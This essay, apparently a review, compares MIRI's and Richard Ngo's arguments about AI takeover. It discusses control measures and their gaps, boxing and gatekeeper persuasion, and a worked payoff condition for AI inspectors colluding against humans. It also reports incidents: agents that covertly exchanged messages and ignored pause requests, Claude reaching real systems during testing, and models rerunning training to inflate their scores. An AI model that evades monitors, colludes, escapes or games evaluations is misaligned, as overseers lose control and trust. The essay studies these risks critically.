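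Since July OpenAI has made its systems easier to stop. An AI monitor alerts staff when an agent seems to be doing something dangerous. Staff must then pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI also describes a central system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

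But the 35 seconds start only when the order goes out. In July the agents had eleven days between regaining internet access and setting off the alert, so a faster switch alone would have made little difference. A halt order also can't stop a copy running on computers that OpenAI doesn't control. And if a superintelligence thought ten thousand times faster than people, as MIRI supposes, 35 seconds would give it the equivalent of four days to think, and 30 minutes would give it almost seven months.

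Detection is still unreliable. Anthropic tried its automated monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, ten times each. According to Axios, the monitoring missed 20 of them all ten times and caught only eight all ten times. Even monitoring this unreliable might deter an AI that couldn't risk failing and didn't know which attacks would go unnoticed, but it would do little against one that knew.

In October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a review of Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and less because of safeguards or training. This supports MIRI's worry, since that protection disappears as models improve. But METR was judging existing models, and its review doesn't show how a superintelligence would fare against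 better defences.

In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed AI chips that would stop working without valid authorisation. This could help even after an AI had escaped, because a stolen copy would need a licence as well as a computer to run. The think tank says that existing versions need to be made harder to circumvent, and that countries with access to such chips would have to coordinate. If they did, escape would be much harder than Yudkowsky and Soares assume in their short answer about pulling the plug.

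### Keeping the AI in a box

MIRI grants that a completely sealed AI would be safe, but thinks it would be useless. One compromise is to let the AI communicate only with a few careful people. In *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, another page of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a single gatekeeper called Alice. To produce miraculous technology from the AI's instructions, Alice will have to do things she doesn't fully understand. The AI can then act in the world through her, even if it never persuades her to break a rule.

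Yudkowsky and MIRI think a smart enough AI could probably persuade the person guarding it to let it out. Yudkowsky once won $20 by playing the AI in a private chat and talking the other player into releasing him. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a forum post, notes that the human gatekeeper has won some of these games. A few games between humans are very weak evidence either way about what a superintelligence could do.

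The argument about Alice is strongest for inventions, which she can't check, and weaker for outputs she can check, such as formal mathematical proofs. A simple program can confirm every step of such a proof, so a confined AI could be useful to mathematicians without anyone having to trust it. Yudkowsky replies in item 30 of his list that people couldn't check any output powerful enough to stop others from building a dangerous AI. He may be right, but that is one very ambitious use for a confined AI, and people could still want one for other purposes.

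Yudkowsky and Soares also say that the whole discussion of isolating an AI has become rather quaint, because companies connect their AIs to the internet and to people's email as fast as they can. Even a company that wants to isolate an AI can fail through an ordinary mistake. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which its model Claude gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Claude had been told that it had no internet access, but the test environment was connected. According to The National CIO Review's *Anthropic Finds Claude Accessed Real Organizations During AI Security Testing*, Anthropic found no evidence that Claude was trying to escape or had aims beyond its task.

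People had left Claude's confinement open, so Claude didn't have to defeat it. An AI with hostile goals could have used the same opening, and the victims might not have stopped it. Axios reported in *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) that two of the three organisations hadn't detected the activity before Anthropic contacted them.

If confinement fails, people could still try to stop an AI as it tries to do harm. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* cites a paper from RAND, an American research institute, that is optimistic about protecting vital infrastructure even from a superintelligence. Defenders would probably want help from AIs, but MIRI doubts those AIs would stay on their side.

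### Setting AIs against each other

In item 34 of the list, Yudkowsky imagines twenty superintelligences with different goals living alongside humanity. He expects them to cooperate with one another and leave humans out, because they could reason reliably about one another's code and humans couldn't. In item 35, he gives the example of an AI that secretly wants paperclips and has to inspect designs by another AI that secretly wants staples. The designer commits to giving half the universe to any inspector that lets a dangerous design through. If the inspector can verify the commitment, it has a reason not to report the danger.

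Whether the inspector accepts depends on what it could get by reporting the plot. Let *p* be the probability that the plot succeeds and the designer keeps its promise, and let *r* be the share of the universe that the inspector expects to get for being honest. Colluding is better for the inspector if

*p*/2 > *r*

With twenty partners sharing equally, the condition is *p*/20 > *r*. An AI that wanted as many paperclips as possible would find almost any human reward tiny by comparison, so it might collude even if *p* were small. An AI that would be satisfied with one large paperclip factory could get everything it wanted by reporting the plot, so it would have no reason to risk colluding.

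Yudkowsky doesn't show that *p* would be high. He stresses elsewhere in the list that nobody can read an AI's plans from the numbers inside it. A superintelligence might be better than people at reading those plans, but it would also have to know that the code it had studied was the code running. It would have to rule out a trap too, because people could stage fake offers to identify disloyal inspectors.

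Yudkowsky makes verification a condition of the deal, and says this condition excludes human-level intelligences. He also offers a version that is easier to verify. The designer could hide a new superintelligence inside the design, built so that a superhuman inspector could see that it would divide the universe between the designer and the inspector. The inspector would then have to understand only the design, which is already its job, but the offer could still be a trap.

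A single AI could also expose the plot. If each of twenty AIs had an independent 10% chance of reporting it, the chance that all of them kept quiet would be 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. Kraus expects there could be billions of highly competent AI agents by the time a superintelligence appears, and suggests using cheap, fast models to read other AIs' memories and messages for signs of malice. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people wouldn't know how to steer any of these agents well enough to keep them loyal. Kraus answers that alignment may be easier than they think, and might not have to be perfect to prevent widespread collusion. The review therefore leaves open whether a takeover would succeed, how hard alignment is, and what happens before superhuman AI arrives, and warns that it is "far too early for skeptics to declare victory".

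The agents in the Hugging Face incident cooperated without verifying one another's code. OpenAI had meant them to work separately, but they found ways to exchange messages, divided up the work, and held back when one of them asked the others to wait. Most ran on the same model and they were working on similar tests, however, so they were not rivals making a deal. Their cooperation was also imperfect, as some ignored requests to pause and some got in one another's way. The incident is therefore weak evidence that twenty superintelligences would form the alliance Yudkowsky describes, but it is a good reason not to count copies of one model as independent guards.

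## How Richard Ngo's more hedged argument differs

Richard Ngo shares MIRI's worry but argues that the outcome depends on conditions people could affect. Ngo, a researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, published the six-part report "AGI safety from first principles" in September 2020 because he found many of the older arguments less relevant to modern machine learning and the newer ones scattered and brief.

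He calls his version the second species argument. People control the world to a greater extent than any other species because human intelligence makes complex societies and advanced technology possible. If AIs become better than people at the tasks that give us this control, and don't want to obey us, humanity might become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. The argument has four premises:

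1. People will build AIs that are much more intelligent than humans.
2. Those AIs will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals.
3. Their goals will be misaligned with ours.
4. Building such AIs would lead to their gaining control of humanity's future.

Ngo claims only that there is a significant chance that this will happen without a concerted effort to prevent it. His fourth premise is also weaker than MIRI's claim, since AIs could control the future without killing everyone. But it is the premise he is second most confident in, after the first, when he judges each one assuming the earlier ones are true.

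### One modern human in the stone age

In the "Control" section of his report, Ngo points out that superior intelligence doesn't by itself imply control. He very much doubts that one modern human, sent to the stone age with only their scientific knowledge, could take over, even though that knowledge would make them far more capable than anyone there. They could be in only one place at a time, couldn't send messages quickly, might die in an accident, and would find almost no infrastructure to use.

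In MIRI's comparison between the 11th century and the 21st, the stronger side is a whole civilisation, with its factories and supply lines. Ngo's visitor has that civilisation's knowledge but none of its equipment. Like the visitor, a newly trained AI owns no industry.

Ngo still doesn't find the comparison very comforting, because software is easy to copy. Training an AI takes much more computing power than running it, so anyone who has enough to train one can run many copies. He expects that a misaligned superintelligence with internet access could buy or hack enough computers to run thousands of copies of itself. He thinks "second species" would then describe the situation better than "a single AGI".

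By a rough calculation, the computers used to train a language model could then run about 100,000 copies of it, each producing 50 tokens (word fragments) a second. This assumes that the developer trained the model for a hundred days on 15 trillion tokens, and that training on a token takes about three times as much computation as running the model on one, which is a common rule of thumb. The real number would probably be lower, because computers usually run these models less efficiently than they train them.

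A hundred thousand modern people would have a much better chance of conquering the stone age than one would, but they would need years to build the industry for a modern army. Similarly, an AI that copies itself gains a population but not the rest of a civilisation. Its copies would benefit from the world's existing factories and networks, but people would own the machines the copies run on.

### Two kinds of disaster

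Ngo describes two ways people might lose control. He takes the more gradual one from Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher. In this scenario, AIs gain influence within the existing economy and political system as they take over companies and institutions, or as people hand over control. Eventually people depend on AIs so heavily that they couldn't recover if many AIs failed or disobeyed at once. No single AI seizes the world. Ngo compares this to how large corporations gain power even when most people disapprove of their goals, though a corporation's human employees keep it at least partly tied to human values.

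Ngo takes the sudden disaster scenario from Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In it, a single AI makes a technological breakthrough largely outside the wider economy and uses it to seize control. Ngo thinks there are very likely some future technologies that would give a decisive strategic advantage to anyone who alone had them, so for him the scenario's plausibility depends on whether AI improves fast enough for one AI to get that far ahead.

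The gradual disaster doesn't require nanotechnology or a secret plan, so objections to those parts of Yudkowsky's story don't apply to it. AIs that already run the power stations don't need to build their own. But people would have many more chances to stop a gradual loss of control. Ngo stresses that taking over the world is very hard, and that people in power usually act when they see their position weakening. They might not act in this case if every step made them richer.

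### How a gain in intelligence feeds back

Ngo names four factors that would affect whether people stay in control of AIs that aren't fully aligned: how fast AI develops, how transparent AIs are, how tightly people constrain their deployment, and how well people coordinate. Speed influences the other three. If AI goes from human level to superintelligence in weeks, people have little time to study it or agree on what to do.

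He thinks that in the long run, speed depends mostly on what happens when AIs do the research that produces better AIs. He asks whether an increase δ in an AI's intelligence would raise the intelligence of the best successor it could develop by more or less than δ. Let *f*(*I*) be the intelligence of the best successor that an AI of intelligence *I* can build. A small δ raises the successor's intelligence by about *f*′(*I*) × δ, so the question is whether the slope *f*′(*I*) is above or below 1.

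Suppose the slope is a constant *r*, and the first successor is better than its maker by an amount *g*. The next improvement is *rg*, then *r*²*g*, and so on. If *r* is 0.5, the improvements never add up to more than 2*g*. If *r* is 0.9, they never add up to more than 10*g*. But if *r* is 1.1, the fiftieth improvement alone is more than 100*g*.

This test counts generations rather than months, so a slope below 1 could still produce a superintelligence quickly if 10*g* is enough and each generation takes a week. The result also depends on how one measures intelligence. If every AI can build a successor with twice its score, a one-point gain in an AI adds two points to its successor, but on a logarithmic scale it adds only one. Nobody has found a natural unit of intelligence that would settle which measure to use.

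Ngo gives reasons to expect fairly continuous progress. Many competing researchers are already trying to build general abilities into AI, so they are unlikely to have missed a simple trick that would produce an enormous jump. Computing power also grows fairly steadily. Progress could still accelerate as AIs do more of the research.

In a 2021 discussion, he added that humans probably pulled far ahead of chimpanzees because of larger brains, a set of small adaptations, and a culture that let people build on what others had learned. He argued that since developers train AIs on human culture from the start, later AIs can't make the same leap by acquiring it. Carl Shulman, another participant, replied that sudden gains could come from other sources. For example, an AI that made fewer errors at each step of a long chain of reasoning might become disproportionately better at engineering or strategy.

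### Evidence on speed from late 2026

AI has already begun to speed up its own development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that progress at Anthropic is about twice as fast as its historical rate, though METR wouldn't be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused roughly 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly.

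The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, revised its expectations in response. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that METR's figures imply a speedup of 1.7 times from AI alone. Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of a speedup that large by November at less than 4%, even in their most aggressive model. Unless people deliberately slow development, they now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

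A speedup of 1.7 times shows that AIs help to build their successors, but it doesn't show whether an improvement of δ yields a further improvement of more or less than δ. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, highlights METR's more relevant conclusion that it saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, observes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. The acceleration is far from certain to compound, because returns that haven't diminished so far could still do so before AIs reach superintelligence.

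AIs did much worse when they had to do a whole research project themselves. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI in which two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, each had 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a training technique. The target was to match the gain from a method that human researchers had recently published and neither model had seen. Sol achieved 35% of that gain on a generous count, but 15% after Epoch adjusted for how much its technique slowed training. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Newer models that already knew about the human method still didn't fully match it.

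These findings are compatible with METR's. AI can save researchers a lot of work while people still choose the ideas and check the results. Epoch tested only one research problem, and Owen and Bye say AI is improving exceptionally fast. But Ngo's test is about successors that AIs develop themselves, and the models Epoch tested couldn't yet do that kind of research unaided.

Rapid progress can still be gradual if each AI is only somewhat better than the last. The philosopher William MacAskill was disappointed by Yudkowsky and Soares's book, and argued in his review that sudden large leaps in intelligence now look unlikely. Small steps would give people more chances to learn from one AI before they build the next. In comments on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MacAskill denied believing that everything will be fine as long as the trend in capabilities holds. He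 thinks that how an intelligence explosion happens and how people govern it matter much more than when it happens.

Clara Collier reviewed the book for Asterisk in *More Was Possible*. In a comment on *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Collier agreed that there is an unacceptably high chance that we all die, and didn't claim that gradual progress would certainly save us. Collier objected that Yudkowsky and Soares set out to show that nothing anyone now plans to do can work. Ngo doesn't have to show this, because he claims only a significant chance of disaster.

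### Transparency, deployment and coordination

If people could see that an AI was planning to betray them, they could shut it down before it acted. Ngo notes that researchers can read and change every number inside an artificial neural network, whereas neuroscientists struggle to measure a living brain. But neuroscientists can study the same kind of brain for decades, while AI designs may change so fast that the tools for understanding them go out of date.

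He also hopes to learn from weaker AIs. If models slightly less intelligent than people keep trying to deceive their supervisors, that is good evidence about smarter ones. Epoch's test gives a small example. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance would make their methods look better, and they acknowledged in their written reasoning that this would inflate the results. Fable 5 wrote that it did this "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Ngo recognises that people would learn much less this way if AIs hid their intentions, as MIRI expects.

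The third factor is how much access people give AIs. It seemed significantly safer to Ngo to run them on secure hardware and let them take only approved actions, such as answering questions. But he thought competition made these restrictions unlikely. Two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, he expected that almost everyone would instead have an AI assistant on their phone.

Ngo doesn't think we should rely on a high level of coordination by default. Countries haven't coordinated well enough to stop global warming, even though it is well documented and gets worse gradually. He expects agreement on AI to be much easier if AI passes human level over decades, and if weaker AIs misbehave in ways that would clearly be catastrophic in stronger ones. The recent evidence on speed is therefore worrying for more than one of his factors, because faster progress leaves less time for transparency research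 and diplomacy.

| Factor | MIRI | Ngo |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | A superintelligence would very quickly gain a decisive advantage | Fast progress could let one AI seize control; slower progress would give people time to react |
| Transparency | A misaligned AI would hide its goals until it was nearly certain to win | Researchers might detect dangerous plans, or learn from weaker AIs, but neither is guaranteed |
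| Deployment | A sealed AI would be safe but useless, and companies won't seal theirs | Tight limits would make AI significantly safer, but competition works against them |
| Coordination | Only an effective worldwide ban would prevent the default outcome | Difficult by default, but easier with slow progress and clear warnings |

### The 2021 debate

In September 2021 Ngo and Yudkowsky debated these questions in a series of online chats moderated by Soares. Ngo agreed that aligning arbitrarily capable AIs looked very hard, but he was more optimistic because he expected AIs to eventually do most of the alignment work. People might then need to align only AIs that were good enough to help with the rest.

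Yudkowsky replied that weaker AIs would have to do something drastic to be of use. Even in the best case, he thought, a few groups would be the only ones with AGI for between three months and two years, and one of them would have to use that time to stop everyone else from building an AI that destroyed the world. His example was releasing nanomachines that melt all GPUs. Ngo suggested using AI to make faster progress on alignment instead. Yudkowsky thought this would be more dangerous than designing nanomachines, because the AI would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail.

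They also disagreed about whether an AI could be superhuman at science without seeking control. Ngo argued that humans want power largely because they evolved to compete with one another, and that developers could train an AI on something quite different, such as proving theorems. Because evolution did very little to optimise human brains for science, he expected an AI with Einstein's ability at science to be much easier to build than one with comparable ability at taking over the world.

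Yudkowsky broadly agreed with this but thought Ngo underestimated how much the two abilities have in common. He argued that you can't build an AI that is very good at driving red cars but can't drive blue ones. The analogy illustrates his view but does little to support it, because driving red cars and driving blue cars are almost the same skill, and the dispute is about whether proving theorems and conquest are anywhere near that similar. Yudkowsky also allowed that one might aim for an AI that could drive blue cars but refused to, just as an AI could have the skills to seize power without wanting it.

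Ngo had a more general reason for doubt. Yudkowsky's early writing had focused on AIs that improve themselves, but AI became powerful mainly because developers trained larger models with more computing power. Ngo suspected that Yudkowsky's arguments about goal-directed reasoning might also turn out to matter less than other developments. Yudkowsky replied that his argument about self-improvement had never been refuted, because it was about what would happen once AI was capable enough. The acceleration METR reported five years later gives his reply some support.

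Ngo expected governments to put about as much competent effort into AI risk as they had into COVID-19, and possibly, though not probably, as much as into climate change. He thought the case for action would grow stronger as people saw more examples of misaligned AI. Yudkowsky thought a ban would take effort on the scale of a world war, including credible threats of force against former allies, because AI, unlike chemical weapons, is profitable. Shulman pointed out that all the most advanced chips depend on one supplier of lithography machines, the Dutch company ASML. This made Yudkowsky slightly more hopeful. He and Shulman agreed that if ASML disappeared, the world would probably need two to ten years to replace it.

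The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is the kind of example Ngo hoped people would learn from. In response, OpenAI tightened its controls and European regulators asked questions, but that is still far less than a wartime effort.

By the end, Ngo thought the risk was higher than he had before. He had concluded that the measures he was considering would take so much competent effort that his initial optimism about governments was not justified. But he found Yudkowsky's arguments about goal-directed reasoning less convincing than he had expected, and he said his views were likely to remain unsettled.

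### The Riemann hypothesis

Ngo also predicted in 2021 that AIs would become superhuman at proving theorems, programming and many kinds of science while being far less general than people had thought necessary for such work. Yudkowsky commented that he was "pretty fine" with an AI proving the Riemann hypothesis before the world ends, but "not so fine" with one designing nanomachinery that protein-built factories could make. He called these "legitimately different orders of problem" and thought only the nanomachinery offered a way to change who controls the future.

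On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it "working with Claude", according to the statement quoted in Yates's *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets computers check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies that both the statement and the proof are correct, after checks with several independent programs.

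The proof fits both views. Ngo expected AI to do extraordinary mathematics without trying to take over the world, and Yudkowsky had allowed for this result. But Yudkowsky had imagined a shallow mind that memorised patterns in proofs, and Ngo a mind that might understand only mathematics and perhaps some other sciences. Claude is a general-purpose model that can also write software and break into computer systems. Its success therefore gives little support to the hope that people can build an AI that is brilliant at science without it also gaining abilities useful for a takeover.

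Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, quotes Yudkowsky calling the hypothesis the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". He compared the news to a private company announcing that it had a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%. This is consistent with what he wrote in 2021, because uranium at 15% is well short of the roughly 90% typical of nuclear weapons, although most of the enrichment work is already done. But Williams also considers the possibility that the ability to solve such problems doesn't extend far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and coding, and that the same AI might struggle to plan a wedding.

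Nanomachinery would be a better test of the disagreement. If an AI designed the kind of machine Yudkowsky described and kept doing what people asked, that would be strong evidence against what he said in 2021.
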